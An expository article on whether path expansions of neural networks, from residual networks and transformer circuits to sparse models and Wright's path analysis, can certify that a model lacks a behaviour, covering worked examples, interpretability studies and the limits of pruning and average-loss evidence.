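# Can path expansions certify that a neural network lacks a behaviour?

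## What a path expansion is and what a claim of absence requires

A path expansion rewrites a neural network's computation by multiplying out its layers, so that the output becomes a sum with one term for each path from input to output. The technique grew out of work on residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its own input, so information can also bypass the layer. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) described image-recognition networks of this type as collections of many paths of different lengths. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to read the behaviour of very small models from their weights.

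The sum accounts for the network's whole output, so it includes every route. If none of these routes produces some unwanted behaviour, whether we can conclude that the network cannot produce it depends on how the terms behave on inputs that nobody has examined, and on what exactly is supposed to be absent.

### From components to routes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in Elhage and colleagues' models). It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

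An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention layer and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer adds its output. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and passes its input through a nonlinear function. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into logits.

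Because everything enters the residual stream by addition, the logits are a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this sum as the embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP layer, each multiplied by $W_U$. These terms are not yet separate routes from the input, because a head in the tenth layer, for example, reads a stream that nine layers have altered, and its term mixes their influences.

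The smallest case that separates the influences has one number $x$ in place of the vector, and two layers that multiply what they read by constants $a$ and $b$. The first layer reads $x$ and adds $ax$, which leaves $(1+a)x$. The second layer reads that and adds $b(1+a)x$. Multiplying out gives

$$(1+a)(1+b)x = x + ax + bx + abx.$$

The term $x$ skips both layers, $ax$ and $bx$ each pass through one, and $abx$ passes through both. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 2$ and an input of 1, these terms are 1, 0.5, 2 and 1, which sum to an output of 4.5. The second layer contributes 3 of this, with 2 coming from the original input and 1 from what the first layer added. Setting $b$ to zero deletes both $bx$ and $abx$, since both pass through the second layer.

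The same principle applies when matrices replace the constants. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form for a residual network with linear layers. The network exactly equals a sum with one term for every subset of the layers. Each term is the product of the matrices in that subset, with the embedding at one end and the unembedding at the other.

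### One attention layer

An attention head works in three steps. First, it multiplies the residual vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ by a value matrix $W_V$. Then, for each destination position $i$, it takes a weighted average of the results, where the weight $A_{ij}$ measures how much position $i$ attends to position $j$. Finally, it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues begin their derivation by merging these steps.

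The averaging mixes positions, while the two matrices act on each vector separately, so the averaging can come before or after either matrix. The notation $A \otimes W$ means mixing the positions according to $A$ and transforming each vector by $W$. A whole head is then $A \otimes W_{OV}$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Two such operations in a row combine by multiplying their corresponding factors, so $(A \otimes W)(A' \otimes W') = AA' \otimes WW'$.

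A transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layer is therefore a product of three factors, one each for unembedding, attention and embedding:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

The identity $\mathrm{Id}$ in the middle factor is the residual stream passing the layer by. Multiplying out gives the expansion:

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E.$$

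The term $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E$ is the direct path, which runs from token to logits without passing through an attention head. It moves no information between positions, so it can only make some next tokens more likely based on the current token. Elhage and colleagues give "Obama" after "Barack" as an example of the regularities it often helps to store. Each of the remaining terms corresponds to one attention head.

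It helps to write the formula for a single logit. Let $D = W_U W_E$ and $M^h = W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$; both are tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the logit of a candidate next token $k$ at that position is

$$\ell_k = D_{k,t_i} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, M^h_{k,t_j}.$$

The table $M^h$ belongs to the head's OV circuit, which determines how an attended token affects the output. The weights $A^h_{ij}$ come from the head's QK circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to. The QK circuit's matrix, $W_{QK}^h$, assigns a score to each pair of current and earlier tokens. Softmax turns the scores for each current token into positive weights that sum to one.

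This division of labour can expose unwanted behaviour. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". For a given amount of attention to "keep", its OV circuit adds the same amounts to the logits whichever preposition is current. So the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models by searching the tables for large entries. A researcher can test a large entry by running the model on suitable text and checking whether the effect reaches the output. There is no comparable test for small entries, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens each table has 2.5 billion entries.

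Later papers use the same split. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies it to models with one layer and one head, with an added vector for each token's position in both circuits and in the direct path. The terms depend on the architecture, however. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) propose a head whose value matrix rotates with the distance between the two tokens. One fixed table per head is not enough for such a model, so their expansion has a separate term for each head at each distance.

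García-Castellanos and colleagues also write the attention pattern as $A^h(X)$, which is safer notation because it shows that the pattern depends on the input $X$. The matrices in the expansion are fixed once training ends, but the model recomputes the attention weights for every text. Elhage and colleagues handle this with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record the attention patterns, then runs again with those patterns held constant. With attention frozen in this way, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and that function is specific to the input that supplied the patterns.

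### What a second layer adds

A second attention layer puts another factor into the product. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the sets of heads in the two layers, multiplying out now gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E + \sum_{h_2 \in H_2}\sum_{h_1 \in H_1} (A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E.$$

The direct path and the single-head terms have the same form as before. The double sum is new and corresponds to $abx$ in the scalar example. In each of its terms, $h_1$ moves information from one position to another, and $h_2$ moves it on from there. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair a virtual attention head, since it has its own attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. With twelve heads in each layer, as in most of their models, the expansion has one direct term, 24 single-head terms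 and 144 virtual heads, and deeper models have far more terms.

The formula also doesn't show that the pattern $A^{h_2}$ now depends on the stream after the first layer has written to it, so a head in the first layer can change where a head in the second layer attends. These influences can be expanded too, but the expansion is more awkward because the attention score multiplies two vectors from the stream, one at the destination and one at the source, and each may carry information that came through a first-layer head.

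In the small two-layer models, the influence through attention was the one that mattered. Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue a sequence that has occurred before, which they named induction heads. A head in the first layer writes onto each position some information about the preceding token. A head in the second layer then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current token, and raises the logit of the token at that position. When the researchers removed all the virtual-head terms while holding the attention patterns fixed, the model's performance hardly changed. The induction heads depend entirely on a first-layer head, but someone who looked only at the logit expansion could conclude that the two layers barely interact. Elhage and colleagues state that their test does not measure interaction through the attention patterns.

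### Layers that do not multiply out

Researchers study attention-only models for convenience. Elhage and colleagues say that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they call their limited progress on those layers a major weakness of their work. MLP layers are hard to expand into paths because they are nonlinear, and a nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the function's values on the parts. Veit and colleagues' formula for residual networks already contains nested terms such as $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$, in which the second layer acts on a sum.

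The scalar example shows what goes wrong. Let the second layer add $b$ times the *square* of what it reads. It then adds

$$b(x + ax)^2 = bx^2 + 2abx^2 + a^2bx^2.$$

The term $bx^2$ is what the layer would add if it read only the original input, and $a^2bx^2$ is what it would add if it read only the first layer's output. The middle term, $2abx^2$, appears only when the layer reads both together, and there is no algebraic basis for assigning it to one route or the other.

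Two recent papers treat the general case with Taylor series, which approximate a smooth function near a point by its derivatives there. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, scale each layer $F_i$ by a small factor $\lambda$ and obtain, for two layers,

$$z + \lambda\,(F_1(z) + F_2(z)) + \lambda^2 F_2'(z)F_1(z) + \text{higher orders}.$$

The cross term contains the derivative of the second layer, not the layer itself, and the higher orders bring in further derivatives. Chen and colleagues expand the network into polynomial terms, one or more for each route, plus a nonlinear remainder. Together, the terms and the remainder equal the network exactly. They warn that the remainder does not, in general, shrink to zero as orders are added, although it could be small in their experiments. The remainder matters a good deal for a claim of absence, because the polynomial terms alone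 only approximate the network and the unwanted behaviour could be in the remainder.

Some parts of a full transformer still multiply out. In a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, the input to each neuron is a sum over routes of the form derived above, with the neuron's input weights in place of $W_U$. The neuron's output also affects the logits linearly. Multiplying the output weights of one component by the input weights of another gives virtual weights, which measure the direct influence of the first on the second through the residual stream. Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's input. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this operation into the neighbouring matrices and treat the rest as an input-dependent multiplier on every route that passes through it.

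### Three kinds of absence

"The model does not do this" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

A *structural claim* is a claim that no route connects one component or input to another. In language models of the type described here, a head at position $i$ can by design read only positions up to $i$, so no later token can affect the logits at an earlier position. In the scalar example, $b = 0$ means that no route runs through the second layer. Such claims hold for every input because they do not depend on which input the network receives.

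An *average claim* says that an effect is small on average over a stated distribution of inputs. If $e(x)$ is the size of the effect on input $x$ and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution, the claim is that $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[e(x)] \le \varepsilon$ for a stated $\varepsilon$. The effect may be the contribution of one path or a property of the final output. Running the model on a sample from $\mathcal{D}$ gives a direct estimate of this average, and a larger sample narrows the uncertainty.

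A *universal claim* says that no input in a stated domain produces the behaviour:

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad g(f(x)) < \tau.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ is the domain, $g$ is a score that measures how strongly an output shows the behaviour, and $\tau$ is the threshold at which the behaviour counts as present. A universal claim can fail while the matching average claim holds. If one input in a million scores 1 and all the others score 0, the average score is one millionth, but any universal claim with a threshold below 1 is false.

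Safety arguments often need universal claims. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the long-term aims of reverse-engineering neural networks, gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim we would like to be able to make. He observes that machine learning usually deals in expected values over a distribution, while safety concerns are about the worst case and inputs unlike those in training. These matter in practice because someone trying to misuse a model can choose inputs from outside the distribution on which the average was measured.

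Olah hoped that a complete list of a model's features (the properties of the input that it represents internally) would let researchers make claims about every feature, though he describes this hope as vague and highly speculative. An earlier article in the same series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, had already pointed out that the useful claim is that a model's features for deception take no part in certain circuits. Proving that it has no such features would be the wrong goal, because a model that represents the world will have to represent deception. The ambition to describe a model completely has since lost some support. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards work it can validate on present-day models.

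### Fixing the domain, the score and the threshold

Computer scientists have long called a statement that a bad thing never happens a safety property. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) restates the asymmetry that makes such statements hard to establish. Each passed test settles the matter for its own input, but no finite list of passed tests covers an infinite set of inputs. Dijkstra made the practical version of this point in 1970, when he remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. A language model with a bounded context has a finite set of inputs, but the set is far too large to test exhaustively. A vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 2,048 tokens, the length in Elhage and colleagues' models, allow roughly $10^{9623}$ full-length inputs.

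Evidence can support a universal claim only once someone has specified $X$, $g$ and $\tau$. If the domain $X$ is every sequence of tokens, it includes long strings of gibberish, on which models may behave strangely and which an attacker can send. Restricting $X$ to sensible questions in English excludes these strings, but nobody has a precise test for which inputs qualify, so a proof has no defined set of inputs to cover. And if the domain can be revised, someone can dismiss any counterexample by declaring it outside $X$.

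Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so a low logit for a forbidden token is not informative by itself; only its distance from the other logits matters. Softmax also gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero, so a model that samples from the full distribution can produce any token, and a claim that it "never" produces one is literally false. The claim must instead be that a probability stays below $\tau$, and it must specify whether that probability is per token, per answer or per million answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that many safety evaluations draw only one output for each input and so neglect this randomness. It also cites work by Huang and colleagues in which changing the sampling settings was enough to get harmful answers, so the definition of $f$ should include those settings.

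A harder problem is whether $g$ measures the behaviour that people care about. The probability of one token is easy to define, but lying does not correspond to any single token. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's internal states away from unsafe regions, gives no worst-case guarantee for this reason. Such a guarantee would need a classifier that matches the safety of the text exactly for all prompts and outputs, but the classifier has to be learned from finite data. If $g$ misses some lies, the model may still tell them even when $g(f(x))$ is proven to stay below $\tau$.

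Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the results can always place it just above the highest score, which makes any finite set of test results consistent with the claim. A threshold can also be so high that the claim is trivially true. If $g$ is a probability and $\tau$ is 1.1, the claim is true of every model.

### An identity on every input, a claim about every input

With the terms in place, the distance between a path expansion and a universal claim becomes visible. Write $c_p(x)$ for the contribution of path $p$ on input $x$. In an attention-only model the expansion says that

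$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) = \sum_p c_p(x).$$

This statement also begins with "for every $x$", so it guarantees that the contributions add up to the output even on inputs nobody has run. It doesn't specify how large the contributions are on those inputs, so it is weaker than its opening can make it seem.

In the scalar example with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, the contributions are fixed multiples of $x$, so the expansion can prove a universal claim. The output is $4.5x$. Suppose the domain is $0 \le x \le 2$, the score is the output itself and the threshold is 10. The largest output is 9, so the coefficients prove that no input reaches the threshold, without anyone running the network. Now let $b$ be 2 when $x$ is at most 1 and 20 when $x$ is larger. For every input up to 1, the four terms are the same as before. At $x = 1.5$ they are 1.5, 0.75, 30 and 15, and the output is 47.25.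 The expansion is exact for every input, but a researcher who had computed it for a thousand inputs below 1 would have seen no sign that the output could exceed 10.

A transformer lies between these two cases. The tables $D$ and $M^h$ of a one-layer attention-only model are the same for all inputs, and anyone with the weights can compute them. The attention weights that multiply $M^h$ vary with the text, as does the activity of the MLP neurons in a full transformer, so these values are known only for texts on which someone has computed them. Establishing the universal claim requires a separate argument that bounds them over all of $X$. Softmax gives a crude bound for attention, since each weight lies between 0 and 1. MLP neurons have no such built-in bound, so one has to be derived from the weights and the range of inputs that can reach the neurons.

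## Missing and negligible connections

A universal claim is easiest to prove when the relevant contribution is zero because no path exists. No attention weight or neuron activity can then increase it, so there is no need to bound it over the domain. Some limits on what a model can do therefore follow from its expansion, without examining the trained weights.

### What the form of the expansion rules out

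A zero-layer transformer embeds the current token and then unembeds it. Its expansion has one term, the direct path, so the logit of a next token $k$ at position $i$ is $D_{k,t_i}$. Two texts that end in the same token therefore get the same prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best approximate how often each token follows the current one. However long it is trained, it cannot match a closing quotation mark to an opening one several words earlier.

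In a zero-layer model, a phrase early in a prompt cannot trigger a harmful answer later, because no path leads from that phrase to the later logits. The model can still produce any particular token, however, because the direct path can raise the logit of any token after any other.

With one attention layer, a token can influence later predictions even if every head's OV table contains only zeros for it. Attending to the token adds nothing to any logit, but it can still draw attention away from other tokens, because the attention weights must sum to one. For example, if a head gives "keep" a weight of 0.8 and we insert a token with an equally high attention score, the weight on "keep" falls to about 0.44, which reduces its effect on the logits. A zero in only one head's table is even weaker evidence that a token has no influence, since Elhage and colleagues note that it may be there only because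 another head already performs the same function.

### What a single head cannot do

The "keep … in bay" error from the one-layer models is also a consequence of the form of the expansion. Elhage and colleagues call a pattern of this type a skip-trigram: an earlier source token $a$, the current token $b$ and a possible next token $c$. What one head adds to the logit of $c$ by attending to $a$ has the form

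$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c).$$

The factor $f_1$ is the attention weight and $f_2$ is an entry in the head's OV table. The attention weight also depends on the other tokens in the text, but the argument relies only on the fact that it is positive and does not depend on $c$.

If the head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", then $f_2(\text{keep},\text{mind})$ and $f_2(\text{keep},\text{bay})$ must both be positive, so the head also raises the two wrong pairings, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

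The errors cannot be made negligible either, because the product of the two incorrect contributions has the same four factors as the product of the two correct ones. Suppose the head attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 after "in" and 0.2 after "at", and its OV table has 4 for "mind" and 6 for "bay". It correctly adds 2 to "in mind" and 1.2 to "at bay", but it also adds 3 to "in bay" and 0.8 to "at mind". Both products are 2.4. The head favours "bay" after both prepositions, and changing the attention weights could not reverse that order after only one of them.

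This negative result holds for every text, but it concerns only one term of the sum. Adding a second head can avoid this limitation. One head attends to "keep" mainly when the current token is "in" and raises "mind", while the other attends to it mainly after "at" and raises "bay". The errors then become as small as the attention weights allow. This solution seems to need a separate head for each phrase. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* likewise notes that a model cannot represent skip-trigrams in the naive way when more of them share a source token than the model has heads.

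That does not hold as a general limit on what a given number of heads can do. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), a set of informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah found that two heads can handle a large number of skip-trigrams that share a source token, with zero loss. In the running example, the first head attends to the current token and behaves as if "keep" had occurred, raising "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". The second head looks for "keep" and adds nothing if it finds it. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added, so the boost to the correct continuation remains only when "keep" is present. Trained models mix the two roles, with each head handling a share of the skip-trigrams.

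The first head in this scheme reads only the current token, as the direct path does, so one head might be enough in a model with a direct path. A limit on a single term limits the model only if no other term can make up for it, and we can't determine that from the factored form alone.

### Small weights in a one-layer model

Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so the practical question is usually what a small connection shows. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer small enough to examine weight by weight. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, four attention heads and an MLP layer. It has no normalisation, so every path is a fixed product of matrices. To trace paths through the MLP layer, they trained a transcoder, a substitute network that predicts the layer's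 output using 4,096 features, and added back its prediction error so the outputs stayed exact.

They then multiplied out the connections among tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that determine attention. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the original parameter count. Training cannot set these weights independently because they are all products of much smaller matrices that share a 256-dimensional residual stream. Some will therefore be large by accident. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

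Their main example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in capitals in some paper titles in the training data. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. The effect is small because other paths lower the same logit.

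The size of a virtual weight is thus a poor guide to its importance, and Turner and colleagues measure two other quantities. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads straight to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to $j$. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, in units called nats.

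In the formula, the "utions" weight is large but has an effectiveness about a thousandth of that of the strongest weights from "IN" because other paths keep $p_j$ close to zero on the sampled text. The same weight could matter a great deal on text where those paths were inactive, so a low score depends on which other paths are active in the sample as well as on the weight itself.

Even a score of exactly zero can have different causes. By the published counts, about 16 million of the virtual weights had no measured effect over some 537 million tokens. Around two million of these can never have an effect, because they would let a position attend to a later one, which the architecture prevents. The rest had no measured effect on this sample but might have one on other text.

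Turner and colleagues then deleted virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Deleting 45% of them raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, deleting 70% by about 0.01 and deleting 85% by 0.07. The unpruned model's loss was 3.38 nats, so most of the virtual weights make very little difference to average performance.

That does not mean most of them do nothing. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. Many of these estimates are too close to zero to be sure of the sign, but tens of percent are still statistically distinguishable from zero. The benefit is very unevenly spread. An estimated 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and an estimated 13.6% would preserve 99%. The rest of the benefit comes from many weights that each help a little, or help a lot on rare occasions, and the mean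 does not distinguish these two cases.

Turner and colleagues also have a sensible criterion for negligible weights. They call a weight practically zero only if its whole confidence interval lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough, because it may do so only because too little data has made it wide. As one yardstick for $\varepsilon$, they divide the 4.94 nats by which the model beats uniform guessing equally among all the virtual weights, which gives about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats each. Calling a weight "negligible" is then a claim about an average that can be checked against a stated threshold.

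One of the worked examples shows the risk of judging connections one at a time. A transcoder feature responds strongly to newline tokens, mostly in blocks of declarations in computer code. Information about position in the text reaches the feature by two routes, one direct and one through attention, and these almost cancel. Across 271 texts, a line fitted to the two inputs had a slope of −0.993, and their sum never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The feature's largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, so those weights alone would suggest that it detects position.

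The direct weight from the newline token to the feature is small. The feature gets most of its input through attention to earlier code tokens such as "public". Attention contributes similarly for other whitespace tokens, but their strong negative weights on the direct path mostly suppress the feature. The newline token has no such negative weight, so the feature fires there. Someone who kept only the large weights would have drawn the wrong conclusion about when this feature fires.

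### What an average loss leaves untested

The pruning results indicate that, on text like the test set, the model predicts nearly as well on average without 70% of its virtual weights. Those weights could still contribute to some rare behaviour.

Suppose a behaviour occurs on one token in a million and depends on the deleted weights, so that deleting them makes the relevant token about 22,000 times less likely. The loss on that token rises by 10 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, a thousandth of the increase caused by deleting 70% of the weights. The pruned model would have lost the behaviour almost completely. If the behaviour is dangerous, a researcher who searched the pruned model for it would wrongly conclude that the original was safe.

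Loss is also the wrong measure for many unwanted outputs, because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next in the text. Suppose a change to the model raises the probability of a forbidden token from one in a billion to one in a thousand at every position, and lowers all the other probabilities in proportion. The average loss rises by about 0.001 nats, a tenth of the increase from the 70% pruning, but the model now produces the forbidden token about once every thousand tokens.

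A larger test set would help with the first problem, but only for behaviours that occur in it. The negligible weights also have no simple way of being removed from the original network, since, as Turner and colleagues point out, removing one virtual weight corresponds to no edit of the original parameters. Getting the pruned network's guarantees would require running the pruned network itself, which at 70% sparsity still has about 99 million weights, roughly 34 times the original's parameter count.

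### A software error that hid real connections

A measurement of absence can also fail because the measuring tool is wrong. This happened in Elhage and colleagues' study of a two-layer attention-only model. To find out which first-layer heads feed which second-layer heads, they computed a score for each pair. For the influence of head $h_1$ on what $h_2$ attends to, by way of the earlier tokens' vectors, the score is

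$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The published diagram showed one first-layer head feeding several second-layer heads (the induction heads) and almost no other connections. Elhage and colleagues concluded that most heads took no substantial part in composition, in which a second-layer head uses the output of a first-layer head.

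The diagram was wrong. As Olah explains in a correction added to the article, the team's software rearranged matrix products to save computation. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other leaves the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) unchanged, and the nonzero eigenvalues too, but it can change the Frobenius norm. A two-by-two case is enough to see this:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

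$AB$ and $BA$ both have trace zero, but $AB$ has norm 0 and $BA$ has norm 1. If the real connection is $BA$ and the software computes $AB$, the connection is missing from the diagram.

The faulty score happened to respond strongly to the link that defines an induction head and to filter out other kinds. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The main positive finding still held, and it had independent support because the induction heads behaved as predicted even on repeated sequences of random tokens. The claim that there was little else connecting the heads had no comparable check. Removing the virtual-head terms could not have revealed the missed link, because it runs through the attention patterns.

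Even the correct score would not establish that two heads are disconnected. The researchers subtracted the value expected for random matrices, so a blank in the diagram means only that the score was no higher than chance. Suppose that one head writes equally to 64 directions in a 768-dimensional residual stream, and that a later head reads equally from 64 directions, exactly one of which the first head writes to. Information passes along that shared direction at full strength. But the diagram would leave this pair blank, because the score is $1/64$, or about 0.016, while random matrices would typically score about 0.036.

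### Training with exact zeros

Another approach is to train a model so that most of its connections are missing. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A zero weight transmits nothing on any input, which is the strongest possible evidence that the connection is missing.

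This supports structural claims about particular connections, but it doesn't completely isolate parts of the model. Normalisation divides every channel of the residual stream by a quantity computed from all of them. At many points the models also keep only the largest quarter of the values and set the rest to zero, so a large value in one channel can set another to zero even when no weight connects them. The models also have a dense table that links the current token directly to every logit, so every output is reachable, although the table is easy to inspect.

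Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, where a circuit is a small set of neurons and channels that can do the task without the others. Their pruning method searches for the smallest such set and replaces every other neuron and channel with its average value over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same training loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the correct type of quotation mark, needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections. But its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit leaves out 32 of them.

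Knowing the mechanism can reveal failures that do not appear in the task data. Another circuit decides whether to close one or two brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the full model did get nested lists wrong when they were long enough, as did similarly capable dense models. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something real, though the analysis was manual and took about a day per circuit.

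Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Their nonzero weights are also still hard to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) used a language model to write short rules for when a given MLP weight matters, then tested the rules on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had a rule that held up reliably, against 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a dense model. The pass mark was 75%, so up to a quarter of a weight's effect on the loss can come from places where the rule predicts none. Such a rule can therefore help explain what a weight does without covering every case in which the weight acts.

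### When the extracted circuit is not the model's own

Pruning can also fail in a way that exact zeros do not prevent. In a replication on small models trained on children's stories, Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually give smaller circuits and that the circuits look interpretable. He then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes, and this difference is much too small to be reassuring.

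The circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the models they came from. In one circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, although in the original model it attends strongly to the name. The circuit worked only because the remaining nodes responded to little except names. Other nodes changed what they responded to, including one that responded to male names in the full model but to female names after pruning.

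A pronoun task with two names shows how pruning can make a real influence look absent. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged …", the correct pronoun is "him", which refers to the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names have opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only this second rule, which always fails when the genders match. The full model got 81% of the same-gender prompts right, so it must have been using the first name. Someone who took one of these circuits for the model's mechanism would have wrongly concluded that the first name has no influence, and the circuit's excellent score on the pruning data would have seemed to support that conclusion.

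Drori blames the pruning method and says that his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. His version set the nodes it removed to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and he concedes that averages might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits. Part of the problem may be normalisation, which can amplify the weak signal of a few surviving nodes enough to determine the output. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values produced larger circuits, which generalised better in one model and worse in another, so this does not seem to be a complete fix.

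Gao and colleagues acknowledged that replacing a node by its average is a lenient test. If a node is truly irrelevant, setting it to any value it takes on ordinary text should not impair the task, and in their early experiments this condition was much harder to meet. A commenter on Drori's post proposes an even stricter test, because pruning removes so many nodes that it can pick a set whose effects offset one another in just the way the task needs. In this test, an adversary chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove and which to leave in place, so as to make the loss as high as possible. The commenter's version requires the adversary to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, since it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise on single inputs. The test therefore finds the worst combination of nodes to remove, but judges each combination by its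 average loss over the prompts.

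## Effects that cancel across paths

A network's output can also be zero when every path is present and strong, if the paths' contributions cancel out. Statisticians began adding up effects along paths a century before anyone did so for transformers, and they had the same difficulty interpreting a total of zero.

### Wright's path rule

The American geneticist Sewall Wright worked out the method around 1920 while studying how heredity and environment determine guinea pigs' coat patterns. He drew a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, and gave every arrow a number, the path coefficient, measuring the strength of that influence. Denis and Legerski (2006), in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*, quote his complaint from 1921 that an ordinary correlation "gives merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence". Under his rule, each path contributes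 the product of its coefficients, and the correlation is the sum of these products.

The paths that contribute to a correlation include those that run back to a common cause and forward again. Only paths that follow the arrows forward contribute to the total effect of one variable on another, which is the change in the second when someone changes the first and everything downstream responds.

The rule has a compact matrix form. Put all the variables into a vector $z$, and let $B_{ij}$ be the coefficient on the arrow from variable $j$ to variable $i$, or zero if there is no arrow. If $e$ holds whatever enters from outside the system, then $z = Bz + e$, and solving for $z$ gives

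$$z = (I-B)^{-1}e = (I + B + B^2 + B^3 + \cdots)\,e.$$

Each entry of $B^2$ is the sum of the products along all two-arrow paths between a pair of variables, each entry of $B^3$ is the same sum for three-arrow paths, and so on. In a system of $n$ variables without cycles, no path has more than $n-1$ arrows, so $B^n = 0$ and the series stops. The expansion of a linear residual network is a special case.

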